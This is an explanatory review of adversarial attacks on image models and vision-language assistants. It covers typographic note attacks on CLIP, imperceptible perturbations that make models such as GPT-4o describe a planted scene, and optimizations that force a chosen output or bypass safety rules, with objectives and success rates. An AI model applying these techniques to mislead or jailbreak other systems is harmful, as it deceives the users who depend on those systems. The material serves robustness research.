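Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it most and computed artificial images to activate it as strongly as possible. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to a picture of the word "spider". In Inception v1, an older image classifier, a neuron that detects people responded to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text.

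Goh and colleagues called these units multimodal neurons, after cells that neuroscientists found in human brains in 2005. One such cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

Many of CLIP's neurons respond to a theme rather than a single object. A "yellow" neuron responds to the colour and to the words "banana" and "lemon", and a finance neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". In a sample of 50 neurons, Goh and colleagues judged 76% to be interpretable, while 18% responded to several unrelated things and 6% followed no pattern they could recognize. But a later paper, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traces how each neuron affects the model's output through the later layers, and finds that each corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. A typographic attack does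 not need one neuron per concept, only a written word that moves the embedding in roughly the direction the object itself would.

### The apple and the iPod

OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that the model was more confident in this answer than in its correct answer for the unlabeled apple.

In digital versions of the test, the researchers placed the word "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. A photograph of a chihuahua was an easier target because CLIP gave the correct breed only 17.5% before any text was added. With "pizza" placed across the dog, CLIP gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%.

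*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports how often such attacks worked on 1,000 photographs. The researchers printed one word at the same eight positions on each photograph, changing 7–8% of the pixels, and counted an attack as successful if the target became the top label and had not been the top label before. The word "trash" produced "waste container" 95.4% of the time, "shark" produced "great white shark" 62.2%, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" 46.5%, and "$$$" produced "piggy bank" 36.4%. The researchers had picked these words by looking for neurons that respond to particular text, or by searching the list of labels for names that worked, so an average word would presumably succeed less often.

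OpenAI stressed that the attack needs only pen and paper, although the search for neurons that react to text used the model's weights.

Part of the error comes from the choice of labels. A list with "apple" and "iPod" has no label for an apple with a note attached. Some early users reported that rewording the labels made these mistakes much rarer, so the encoder's output still contained information about the apple, at least in those cases.

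Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried many variations by hand. CLIP classified an apple labelled "bee" as a bee with more than 98% confidence. A small "bike" label on a photograph of a Model T car lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, but a larger "mountain bike" label did change it. In one picture, black letters overrode the object but red ones did not. Misspelt words still overrode a picture of a golf ball, but changing "Granny" to "Grannie" on another label was enough for CLIP to identify the object shown instead. Most of these results come from single images, so they suggest what might matter but not how often it does.

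### Why an image encoder learns to read

The usual explanation for CLIP's ability to read text in images is that it was trained to match images with their captions. If a photograph shows a shop with a sign reading "bakery" and the caption contains the same word, reading the sign is an easy way to match the two, whether or not the encoder recognizes the bread in the window.

Such captions are common. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) examined LAION-2B, a public collection of web images and captions that developers have used to train open versions of CLIP. Of the images examined, 54.6% contained text, and about 60% of the captions for those images repeated at least one visible word exactly. So in roughly a third of all the pairs, reading the text would help a model match the image to its caption. Larger words were more likely to reappear in the caption, which may be one reason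 larger labels make stronger attacks. OpenAI has not released the data behind its own CLIP, so applying this explanation to the original model requires assuming that its captions were similar.

Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, found that the ability to read text in images appears abruptly after long training, whereas understanding of what the images show grows gradually from the start. A model with less training might therefore resist typographic attacks only because it cannot read yet.

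### Into models that write text

A model that writes its answers has two advantages over CLIP. Its grid of visual features can describe both the apple and the note, and the user's question indicates which one matters. Researchers did not know whether these advantages would protect such a model until they tested it.

In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024), Cheng, Xiao and colleagues varied the position, opacity and colour of the added words. They also reported that more informative prompts can weaken the attack. Other researchers made the words more persuasive. According to *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defences, Qraitem and colleagues had a vision-language model itself write misleading text to suit the picture. SceneTAP, a 2025 method, uses a language model to plan both the wording and a place where the text looks natural. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports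 that SceneTAP misled leading models of its time even when the text was in a physical scene.

Most studies had added the words digitally to existing photographs. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 1,162 photographs of real handwritten notes. Nine people took them with their own smartphones in homes, shops and streets. Each photograph shows an object beside a sticky note bearing an unrelated English word, such as a clock beside a note reading "taxi". The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words, including some relevant to driving, such as "pedestrian".

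Each photograph has two edited copies. In one, the researchers painted over the writing in the note's colour, leaving the note blank. In the other, they replaced the writing with the same word in a printed font. The three versions differ only in the writing, so if a model's answer changes between them, the cause must be the writing (or chance, in models whose answers vary from run to run).

The researchers asked models that generate text what the image depicts and gave them two options, the object and the attack word, in random order. For CLIP-style models, they compared the image's cosine similarity to each label. The table gives the year and percentage of correct answers for some of the about 110 models they tested.

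| Model | Year | Blank note | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 (OpenAI) | 2021 | 98 | 37 | 22 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels (OpenAI) | 2021 | 99 | 34 | 26 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 2023 | 99 | 81 | 75 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 2024 | 98 | 58 | 61 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 2024 | 99 | 58 | 55 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 2024 | 99 | 85 | 85 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 2024 | 99 | 71 | 75 |
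| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 99 | 85 | 87 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2025 | 97 | 58 | 65 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 2025 | 99 | 52 | 65 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 2025 | 97 | 82 | 84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 99 | 88 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 99 | 91 | 90 |

OpenAI's CLIP models scored 34% and 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they labeled the image by the note more often than by the object. Across 99 CLIP-style models, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and printed words by 36. Larger notes lowered accuracy more.

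The two-choice format probably overstates the danger in ordinary use, because one of the choices is the attacker's word. Someone asking an open question about a clock would not suggest "taxi". On the other hand, these notes were a very simple attack, with words unrelated to the scene and no effort to make them convincing.

The scores also become outdated quickly. The newest models in the table are from 2025, well behind the assistants of late 2026, and GPT-4o lost less than three points even in its August 2024 version. Open systems still do worse. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) finds that irrelevant words still bias CLIP encoders. It also reports that changing the encoder components that carry written words substantially improves the answers of several recent text-generating models under attack, so the attack had almost certainly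 been lowering their accuracy.

### Whether a larger language model helps

The LLaVA models all use the same OpenAI encoder, which on its own chose the object only 34% of the time. With a language model attached, LLaVA chose it 58% of the time at 7 and 13 billion parameters and 85% at 34 billion. A version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chose it only 40% of the time. The encoder's features must therefore retain information about the object, which some language models use better than others.

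Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models reduce the weakness, but the evidence supports this only loosely. LLaVA did not improve between 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma 3 got worse between 4 and 12 billion, and both improved sharply only in their largest versions. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion, did worse than LLaVA with 34 billion. Models in a family can also differ in more than size. The argument is weaker still for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, whose sizes are not public.

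They also suggest that text-writing models inherit the weakness from their encoders. This is plausible for LLaVA but less so for Gemma 3, which has a SigLIP-style encoder. Its two smaller versions scored 58% and 52%, while a related but not identical SigLIP model scored 81% on its own. In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had ranked as safer, keeping the language model and training the same. Robustness did not clearly improve, and general performance fell, so developers cannot count on a better encoder to fix the problem.

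Against models that generate text, attacks with handwritten and printed words succeeded at similar overall rates, which Westerhoff and colleagues take as support for using printed words in research. But on average the two versions gave different outcomes for 220 of the 1,162 images. CLIP-style models were clearly more vulnerable to printed words, so tests with printed words overstate the threat that handwriting poses to them.

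### Training data and the choice of word

SCAM also provides evidence on the caption explanation. Westerhoff and colleagues compared CLIP models with the same design, ViT-B/16, trained on different data. The model trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection, chose the object 88.7% of the time despite the note. The model trained only on the CommonPool image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated as highly similar did so 71.2% of the time. This filter probably favours captions that repeat words visible in the image, because CLIP recognises those words and gives the pairs high scores. A model trained on the filtered pairs would then also learn to rely on written words.

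The same comparison fits the finding that models learn to read late in training. A model trained on the large version of another collection, DataComp, scored 80.1%, and one trained on the extra-large version scored 68.4%. A high score in this comparison can therefore mean only that the model cannot read the note.

SigLIP models did better than CLIP models trained on the same data (76% against 69%). Encoders that divide the image into smaller patches were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because small patches preserve the shapes of letters. The number of parameters in the encoder made no noticeable difference.

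An attacker can also do better by choosing which word to put on each image. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) studies an attacker who wants to mislead a model about a set of images without repeating a word, since repetition would make the attack easier to notice. The researchers first put each word on every image to measure how strong it was. They also recorded the probability the model gave the correct label before the attack. Images that the model recognized confidently were harder to attack, so one strategy is to put the strongest words on those images.

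Another strategy pairs words with images by text–image similarity, which raised the success rate on CLIP by 21% compared with random choices. This is probably because similar labels have close scores. On a photograph of a dog, the label "cat" needs a smaller increase to overtake "dog" than "lorry" does. The drawback for the attacker is that the resulting error is less drastic.

### Letters or meaning

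Researchers disagree about what the encoder takes from a written word. It might extract the meaning, so that "couch" and "sofa" have nearly the same effect. Or it might mainly match letter shapes, as it would a texture, and link certain shapes to certain objects. A 2022 study by Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, summarized in *QuISE*, attributed typographic attacks to the entanglement of written and visual concepts in CLIP's encoder, but entanglement is compatible with either account.

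The observations of Goh and colleagues suggest that CLIP responds to both the meaning and the spelling of written words. "Trash" produced the label "waste container" and "meow" produced "Siamese cat", though neither word resembles its label. One neuron responds to "Thank you", "Merci" and "Danke", while another responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common but their first letters. When the researchers turned pictures of words into vectors, the closest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris" but also "Francis", and those of "Xbox" included both "Nintendo" and "Lightbox". When Noever and Noever wrote "beetle" on an apple, CLIP labelled it "bee", which could reflect either meaning or spelling, since a bee is also an insect and "bee" is the first three letters of "beetle".

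Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, built the ToT dataset to test whether an encoder extracts a written word's meaning or matches its shape. The dataset contains pairs of synonyms that look different and pairs of look-alike words with different meanings, such as "adapt" and "adopt". An encoder that extracts meaning should place the synonyms close together and the look-alikes far apart, while one that matches shapes should do the opposite.

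They measured how well each layer of the encoder separated the words by meaning, and each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its representations vary. In the early layers, spelling and meaning competed. In the later ones, intrinsic dimension fell and accuracy on meaning rose, but most of that gain came from telling similar spellings apart. A model that can distinguish "adapt" from "adopt" will confuse their meanings less, even if it understands neither. Words separated clearly by meaning only in the final block of layers.

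Wang and Ma conclude that the models build their representation of text largely from its visual texture and that, contrary to what researchers commonly assume, meaning does not accumulate steadily with depth. This need not contradict Goh and colleagues, whose multimodal neurons sit near the end of the encoder, where meaning should be present on either account. *Dyslexify* (2025) shows that a simple classifier can recover the written label from CLIP's final layer with over 99% accuracy, but this does not settle the matter, because spelling alone would be enough to identify the label.

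The dispute matters little for an attack on CLIP itself, because CLIP compares the labels with the encoder's final output, where a word such as "trash" already has some meaning. It could matter more for text-writing models such as Qwen3-VL, whose language model also receives features from earlier levels of the encoder. If Wang and Ma's result holds there, those features would describe the letters more than the meaning, and the language model would do some of the reading itself. That would not necessarily make the attack stronger. In Westerhoff and colleagues' tests, larger language models were better both at reading text in images and at ignoring the notes, so a model can read well and still resist the attack, provided it can identify when the writing is relevant to the question.

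## 2023 to 2026: small perturbations that replace what the model sees

A faint perturbation can mislead a model as badly as a visible note stuck to an object, while people see only the original picture. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) altered a photograph of a military tank so slightly that it looked unchanged, and the open model Granite-Vision described it as an ambulance.

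If the visual tokens resemble those a photo of an ambulance would produce, the language model can reason correctly about ambulances and still be wrong about the actual photograph. For example, if a user asked whether the vehicle was armed, the model would presumably answer no.

### Matching the embedding of another picture

To plant a scene, the attacker chooses a target image x_tar that shows it and looks for a perturbation δ that solves

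maximize cos( f(x + δ), f(x_tar) ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where x is the original image and f is the image encoder. PGD can do the climbing. A sentence can also serve as the target, in which case the text encoder's vector for the sentence takes the place of f(x_tar).

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of target in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. They paired ordinary photographs with randomly chosen captions of other scenes and used Stable Diffusion to generate an image from each caption. Then they ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, which took less than a second per image.

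The text target looked much better on the surrogate. With one CLIP encoder, it raised the similarity between the photograph and the target caption from 0.14 to 0.57, while the picture target raised it to 0.30. But the generated picture, which does show the scene, scored 0.31. An image that scores far above a genuine example probably does so because of a quirk in that encoder, and Zhao and colleagues suspect overfitting.

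They then gave the perturbed images to six open models and asked what each image contained. The table shows the similarity between each model's answer and the target caption, averaged over five CLIP text encoders.

| Model | No attack | Text target | Picture target | Picture target, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
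| Img2Prompt | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Unrelated sentences score about 0.4 on this scale, so the transferred perturbation had almost no effect on LLaVA or Img2Prompt. The paper lists scores for surrogates that include two CLIP encoders, but not the larger one inside LLaVA. BLIP's high score is weak evidence of transfer because Zhao and colleagues also used BLIP as a surrogate. The paper prints identical text-target figures for BLIP and BLIP-2, so one of those rows may be a copying error.

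The last column adds a query-based attack, which uses 100 slightly altered copies of the perturbed image at each step. If S(x) is the similarity between the model's answer and the target caption, the estimated gradient is

(1 / Nσ) · Σₙ [ S(x + σδₙ) − S(x) ] · δₙ

where the δₙ are random directions, σ is the size of the trial change and N is the number of copies. Directions that brought the answer closer to the target get a positive weight and the others a negative one. This helped on all six models, most of all on Img2Prompt. It also means sending hundreds of nearly identical images to the target, which a commercial provider could notice.

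These scores are averages, and the study sets no threshold for counting an answer as a success. An average of 0.54 could mean that every answer became slightly more similar to the target or that a few answers matched it closely.

### From open models to commercial assistants

In September 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tried a transfer attack on a commercial chatbot that had recently begun to accept images. Their main attack was untargeted. It pushed the image's embedding away from where it started, on several surrogates at once:

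maximize Σᵢ |fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵢ(x)|²

The test of Bard used 100 photographs and a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice that of Zhao and colleagues. An attack counted as successful only if Bard named the main object wrongly, so an invented detail or a wrong colour did not count. Bard got 22% wrong and refused to describe another 5%. It described one panda's face as a painting of a woman's face.

The same images misled GPT-4V, OpenAI's first assistant to accept pictures, 45% of the time. Bing Chat named the wrong object for 26% of them and refused to describe 30% because it detected noise. Baidu's ERNIE Bot, the weakest of the four, got 86% wrong. Without an attack, the error rate was at most 4%. Dong and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's higher error rate compared with Bing Chat partly to its tendency to give a vague description where Bing Chat would refuse. Some of GPT-4V's errors may therefore be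 cases where the model missed the source concept but didn't identify a specific other concept in its place.

The study also gave early evidence that several surrogates work better than one when the target is a commercial VLM. On 20 of the photographs, perturbations computed on a single encoder fooled Bard at most 5% of the time. The rate was 10–15% with two encoders and 20% with three. A rise from one photograph to four is too small to measure the size of the effect, but later work with more images also suggests that using several surrogates helps.

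### Random crops

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, returned to planting a chosen scene. They developed their method, M-Attack, after examining why earlier attacks failed on commercial models. When those attacks failed on Google's Gemini 2.0, between 45% and 76% of the answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The perturbations had damaged the original scene without replacing it, and were spread almost evenly over the picture with no visible structure.

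M-Attack changes one thing in each step of the optimization. The program cuts a random crop covering between half and all of the perturbed image, enlarges it to full size, and moves the crop's embedding towards the target's. It averages the similarity over three CLIP encoders:

maximize the average over j of cos( fⱼ(crop(x + δ)), fⱼ(x_tar) )

The crop changes at each of the 300 steps, so a pattern that works only when the encoder receives the whole image helps little. Many parts of the image have to suggest the target on their own. The centre falls inside most crops, and details of the target build up there.

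With perturbations limited to 16/255, M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 95 of 100 images. On the same images, the objective of Zhao and colleagues succeeded on 2% and the method from the Bard study on 9%. AnyAttack, a 2024 method that trains a network to produce perturbations, succeeded on 42%, and AdvDiffVLM, the diffusion-based attack on commercial models, succeeded on 2%.

Cropping the perturbed image was essential, while cropping the target hardly mattered. Small rotations and shifts worked about as well as crops, but random colour changes did not. Using one encoder instead of three reduced success by about 40%.

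M-Attack's success rate varied greatly between companies' models. It was 95% on GPT-4.5, 94% on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 78% on Gemini 2.0, but only 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Smaller perturbation budgets widened the relative gap. At 8/255 the rates were 82% for GPT-4o, 46% for Gemini 2.0 and 5% for Claude 3.5, and at 4/255 they fell to 26%, 11% and 1%.

Models that reason at length before answering were no more resistant to these attacks than other models. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the reasoning happens only in text and both kinds of model have similar vision components. If so, a model that reasons longer only draws more conclusions from the wrong scene. Longer reasoning could still help a model that can return to the image and inspect parts of it, although M-Attack's crops make those parts misleading too.

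### What "over 90%" counts

To judge an attack, Li and colleagues had the target model describe the perturbed image and the target image, and a language model scored how similar the two descriptions were. An attack succeeded if the score exceeded 0.3. This test is lenient, because the scoring instructions use 0.3 to 0.5 for descriptions that share a general theme but differ. In a larger run on 1,000 images, the success rate dropped quickly under stricter tests.

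| Similarity required | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Li and colleagues also used a measure that does not depend on the threshold. They labelled each target image by hand with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and counted how many appeared in the model's description. GPT-4o mentioned at least one keyword for 82% of the images, more than half of the keywords for 54%, and all of them for 13%.

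How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. To hide a tank, an attacker only needs the model to describe something else, so the lenient figure is close to the relevant one. But if the attacker wants the model to output a claim about a particular event, the details have to be right, and 40% or even 13% is a better estimate than 95%.

*V-Attack* (2025), which presents a method for changing one concept at a time, reports that some commercial models accepted the false content of a noisy image but added that the image might be AI-generated. This warning gives users a reason to doubt the answer.

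### Attacks on the encoder alone

The tank that became an ambulance comes from a white-box attack on open models. Zini and colleagues had access to the exact encoder and used only that part, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four VLMs they tested. Attacking a model with a larger language model therefore takes no more compute if the encoder is the same, as it is in the 3-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. They minimized the mean squared difference between the two embeddings instead of maximizing their cosine similarity, so the attack also took the vectors' lengths into account.

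The test used 1,000 photographs paired with random targets, and a small language model judged whether the VLM's one-sentence description matched the target. The table gives the success rates, with perturbation budgets converted to steps out of 255.

| Budget | Granite-Vision 3.2 | FastVLM | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 41% | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 26 | 47% | 28% | 21% | 2% |
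| 51 | 46% | 30% | 25% | 2% |

Zini and colleagues had access to the encoder, yet their attack did worse than M-Attack did on GPT-4o without such access. Much of the difference may come from how success was judged. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, which Li and colleagues' scale describes as the same subject with the core meaning aligned, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 40%, close to Zini and colleagues' rate on Granite-Vision. Zini and colleagues also ran only 50 steps and used no crops. Their experiment can't show whether Phi-3.5-Vision resisted the attack because its encoder is more robust or because the attack suits it badly.

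When any different description counted as a success, the attack worked at least 93% of the time on all four models. Removing a concept is much easier than inserting one. But this criterion is looser than the one in the Bard study, because the judge here compared whole descriptions and not just the main object.

*XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this kind of damage by changing only 1,532 pixels in a 384-by-384 image, about 1% of the total, along two thin crossing lines. With so few pixels, the attack loses most of the tiny effects that add up in a full-image perturbation. It moves the image's embedding towards a set of target sentences and away from sentences that describe the original, and it penalizes sharp jumps along the lines.

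Accuracy on 300 photographs of everyday scenes fell from 93% to about 41% for OpenAI's CLIP, and from 97% to 30% for a smaller open version of CLIP. Among six text-writing models, the share of consistent captions fell by up to 59 percentage points and the share of correct answers by up to 44. These figures measure disruption, so they don't show that an X can make a model report a scene the attacker chose.

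In Hu and colleagues' own evaluation, GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the original photographs at 3.65 out of 4 and that of the attacked ones at 2.7 to 2.9. This casts doubt on their claim that the lines are imperceptible, and a person who knew what to look for might well find the X.

### Fixing the words instead of the scene

Embedding matching gives the attacker control over the scene but leaves the wording to the language model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, fixed the wording itself. Their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack chooses an output t₁, t₂, … and searches for a perturbation that makes the model produce it token by token (a token is a word or part of one):

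maximize Πᵢ P( tᵢ | x + δ, question, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁ )

The gradient has to travel back through the language model as well as the encoder, so the attacker needs the weights of the whole system. Ordinary PGD failed in their trials on LLaVA, which they blame on the long chain of dependent probabilities and on the abrupt way PGD cuts values back to the budget. They therefore wrote each pixel value as

x_low + s(z) · (x_high − x_low)

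where x_low and x_high are the limits that the budget allows and s squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. The program can then change z freely, because the pixel can't leave the permitted range. It also averages gradients over earlier steps to smooth the search.

Wang and colleagues tested 500 combinations of image, question and required output on four open models. The attacks produced the required output in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the question. One required output was the full name of a scientific conference, which does not describe a scene. An attacker using embedding matching could not force such an answer, except perhaps by choosing a target picture that contains the words.

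Wang and colleagues argue that images are more vulnerable than text because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, whereas a word can only be swapped for another word. In their tests, random noise in the image shifted the output probabilities more than synonyms in the question did. They also offer a proof that the safe radius around an image is smaller than the one around text. But they measure one radius in pixel values and the other in changes to word vectors, so it's hard to know what the comparison means for a real attack.

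### Holding across questions

An image optimized for one question may fail with another, and an attacker who uploads an image usually doesn't know what users will ask about it. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested images with the question used in the optimization, with similar questions, and with questions unrelated to the image. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model produced the response the attacker wanted.

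| Model | Attack | Same question | Similar questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Manipulation Attack | 98.8% | 51.2% | 8.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Manipulation Attack | 94.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Manipulation Attack | 85.6% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
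| Qwen2.5-VL | Attention Hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |

Plain PGD did better here than the earlier report of its failure suggested. It reached 69% on LLaVA with the original question, and on InternVL-2.5 it carried over to similar questions 34% of the time, ten times as often as the Manipulation Attack. Fitting an attack more closely to one question seems to make it transfer less well to others, much as the text target of Zhao and colleagues fitted one encoder too closely.

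Attention Hijacking gets its name from the weights, called attention, that a language model gives to earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In examples from InternVL-2.5, an image that still worked with a new question kept most of this weight on the visual tokens. When the image failed, the question's own tokens had regained influence. The attack therefore adds a penalty to the usual objective:

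max( 0, r − A_image / A_text )²

where A_image is the average attention on a visual token, A_text the average on a token of the question, and r the ratio the attacker wants. The program adds this up over many parts of the language model and over all tokens of the required response.

The improvement is large enough to suggest that attention helps cause success and doesn't just accompany it. But the method also shrinks its step size during the search, so some of the improvement could come from steadier optimization.

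Embedding matching largely avoids the problem because, in designs like LLaVA's, the encoder processes the image without the question, so the visual tokens are the same whatever the user asks. Dong and colleagues found that images that fooled Bard with one request for a description also fooled it when the request was reworded. In examples from Zhao and colleagues, MiniGPT-4's answers to follow-up questions were still about the planted scene. The answers also suit each question, whereas a model under Attention Hijacking gives everyone the same sentence, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it", and most users would soon notice something wrong.

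### Why a perturbation carries over to another model

It is not obvious why a perturbation computed on three CLIP encoders should also work on a closed model such as GPT-4o. The best-known explanation is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Image collections contain patterns that help predict the label, but that people cannot make sense of and that an attacker can reverse with a change too small to notice. The paper calls these non-robust features. Training for accuracy favors using them, which leaves the model open to such attacks.

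A perturbation transfers between models if they have learned the same features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) stresses that these features also predict the labels of new, real photographs, so they are not accidents of one training set. Two models with different designs and different data can therefore both learn them. On this view, the perturbed image of a tank contains statistical evidence of an ambulance that only the models use.

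This account helps explain several results above. A perturbation that has to work on three encoders can't rely on the quirks of any one of them, and a pattern that survives random crops is less likely to depend on one exact layout. Li and colleagues also found that matching whole images without crops produced the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates but the lowest success on commercial models. Past a certain point, a perturbation scores better on a surrogate only by exploiting that surrogate's quirks further.

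But the features that transfer best may be visible. When Zhao and colleagues magnified their perturbations and ran a captioning model on them, they found no trace of the target scene. Li and colleagues, however, point to fine details of the target in M-Attack's perturbations. At 16/255, part of the attack's success may come from a very faint image of the target, made of features that people also use. If so, Ilyas and colleagues' theory would explain only some of the transfer.

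### Why some image attacks stay with one model

Attacks also fail to transfer in ways that shared features alone do not explain. Two studies from 2024 found that images optimized to make one VLM ignore its safety rules almost never worked on another. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that attacks on the input that models share can transfer, while attacks on a model's internal representation transfer only if the other model arranges its representation in the same way.

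The proof covers a simple case. One network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w turns that representation into an output. A second network uses Q⁻¹φ(x) and Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any perturbation of the input changes both outputs equally. But if the same change δ is added to each network's representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ.

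If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the strongest attack on the first network has an effect on the second that averages zero. Its typical size, as a share of the original effect, is

√( 2 / πH )

For a representation with 1,024 numbers, that is about 2.5%, and half the time it points the wrong way.

Gupta and colleagues then looked at real VLMs, all of which join an encoder to a language model through a small trained projector, like the matrix W in LLaVA. They compared how pairs of models represented the same 100 photographs. No two models had similar representations just after the projector, but models built on the same language model had similar ones in the last layer. The attack transferred when it altered the projector's output directly and was optimized on the language model alone. They conclude that the projector blocks ordinary image attacks from transferring.

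The proof doesn't show this, because a perturbed image is a change to the input, and under the theorem such a change should transfer between two networks that compute the same function. To avoid this problem, Gupta and colleagues treat the image as a disturbance of the language model's internal state, which is a reasonable picture of these systems but not the case they proved. Their argument rests mostly on the measurements of the projectors. They also note that their similarity measures are rough and that they did not cover models that combine images and text from the start.

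M-Attack, an image attack that transfers very well, can be reconciled with them because it never uses a projector. It makes the encoder's output resemble what a real picture of the target would produce, and every working VLM can turn such outputs into a correct description, however its projector arranges them. An attack optimized to produce particular words may fail on other VLMs, because it can exploit directions in the encoder's output that matter only to one projector and one language model. If this explanation is right, making a model see a false scene should transfer better than making it output a chosen sentence, provided the encoders are similar.

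The Bard study comes closest to a direct test. Besides pushing the embedding away, Dong and colleagues tried optimizing images through three complete VLMs towards a target sentence. That attack made Bard name the wrong object 10% of the time, compared with 22% for the attack on the encoders. The researchers give much the same reason for the gap, that vision encoders resemble each other more than language models do. The two attacks used different surrogates and only 100 images, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't settle it.

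The similarity of the encoders may also explain why extra surrogates help in some studies and not in others. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on ten small image classifiers, computing the attack on more of them did not improve transfer. Those classifiers had the same design and differed only in their random starting values, so any one of them was already a good substitute for the rest. Using varied surrogates did improve transfer to Bard and GPT-4o, which were unlike the surrogates used to attack them.

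The best mix of surrogate encoders depends on the target model. When Li and colleagues dropped CLIP ViT-B/32, one of M-Attack's three encoders, the success rate fell from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o and from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5. Adding BLIP-2 as a surrogate instead of another CLIP model raised success on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 but lowered it on Claude 3.5. Gupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' internal representations grow more alike as the models get larger. If that also holds for image encoders, the choice of surrogates will matter less.

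## 2024 to 2025: logos and misspelt words that change judgements about people

A visible cue can mislead a model without naming the target. The best-known example comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image classifiers. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the characters name a carton factory or a person to contact there. A classifier can therefore learn to associate such a watermark with cartons and label those pictures correctly whatever the box looks like.

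Li and colleagues laid a transparent watermark over ImageNet's test images. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on real cartons rose by 40 percentage points. In one example, it labelled a goldfish as a carton. The watermark read "shortcut" in Chinese, which has nothing to do with packaging, so the presence of the characters mattered more than their meaning.

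*Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) added random Chinese characters to 998 images and examined how the label scores of 20 classifiers changed. The characters affected "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton". In GoogLeNet, an older network, up to 285 of the 1,000 labels were sensitive to them. Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals had weaker effects, mainly on labels such as "web site" and "book jacket", for which writing is a sensible clue.

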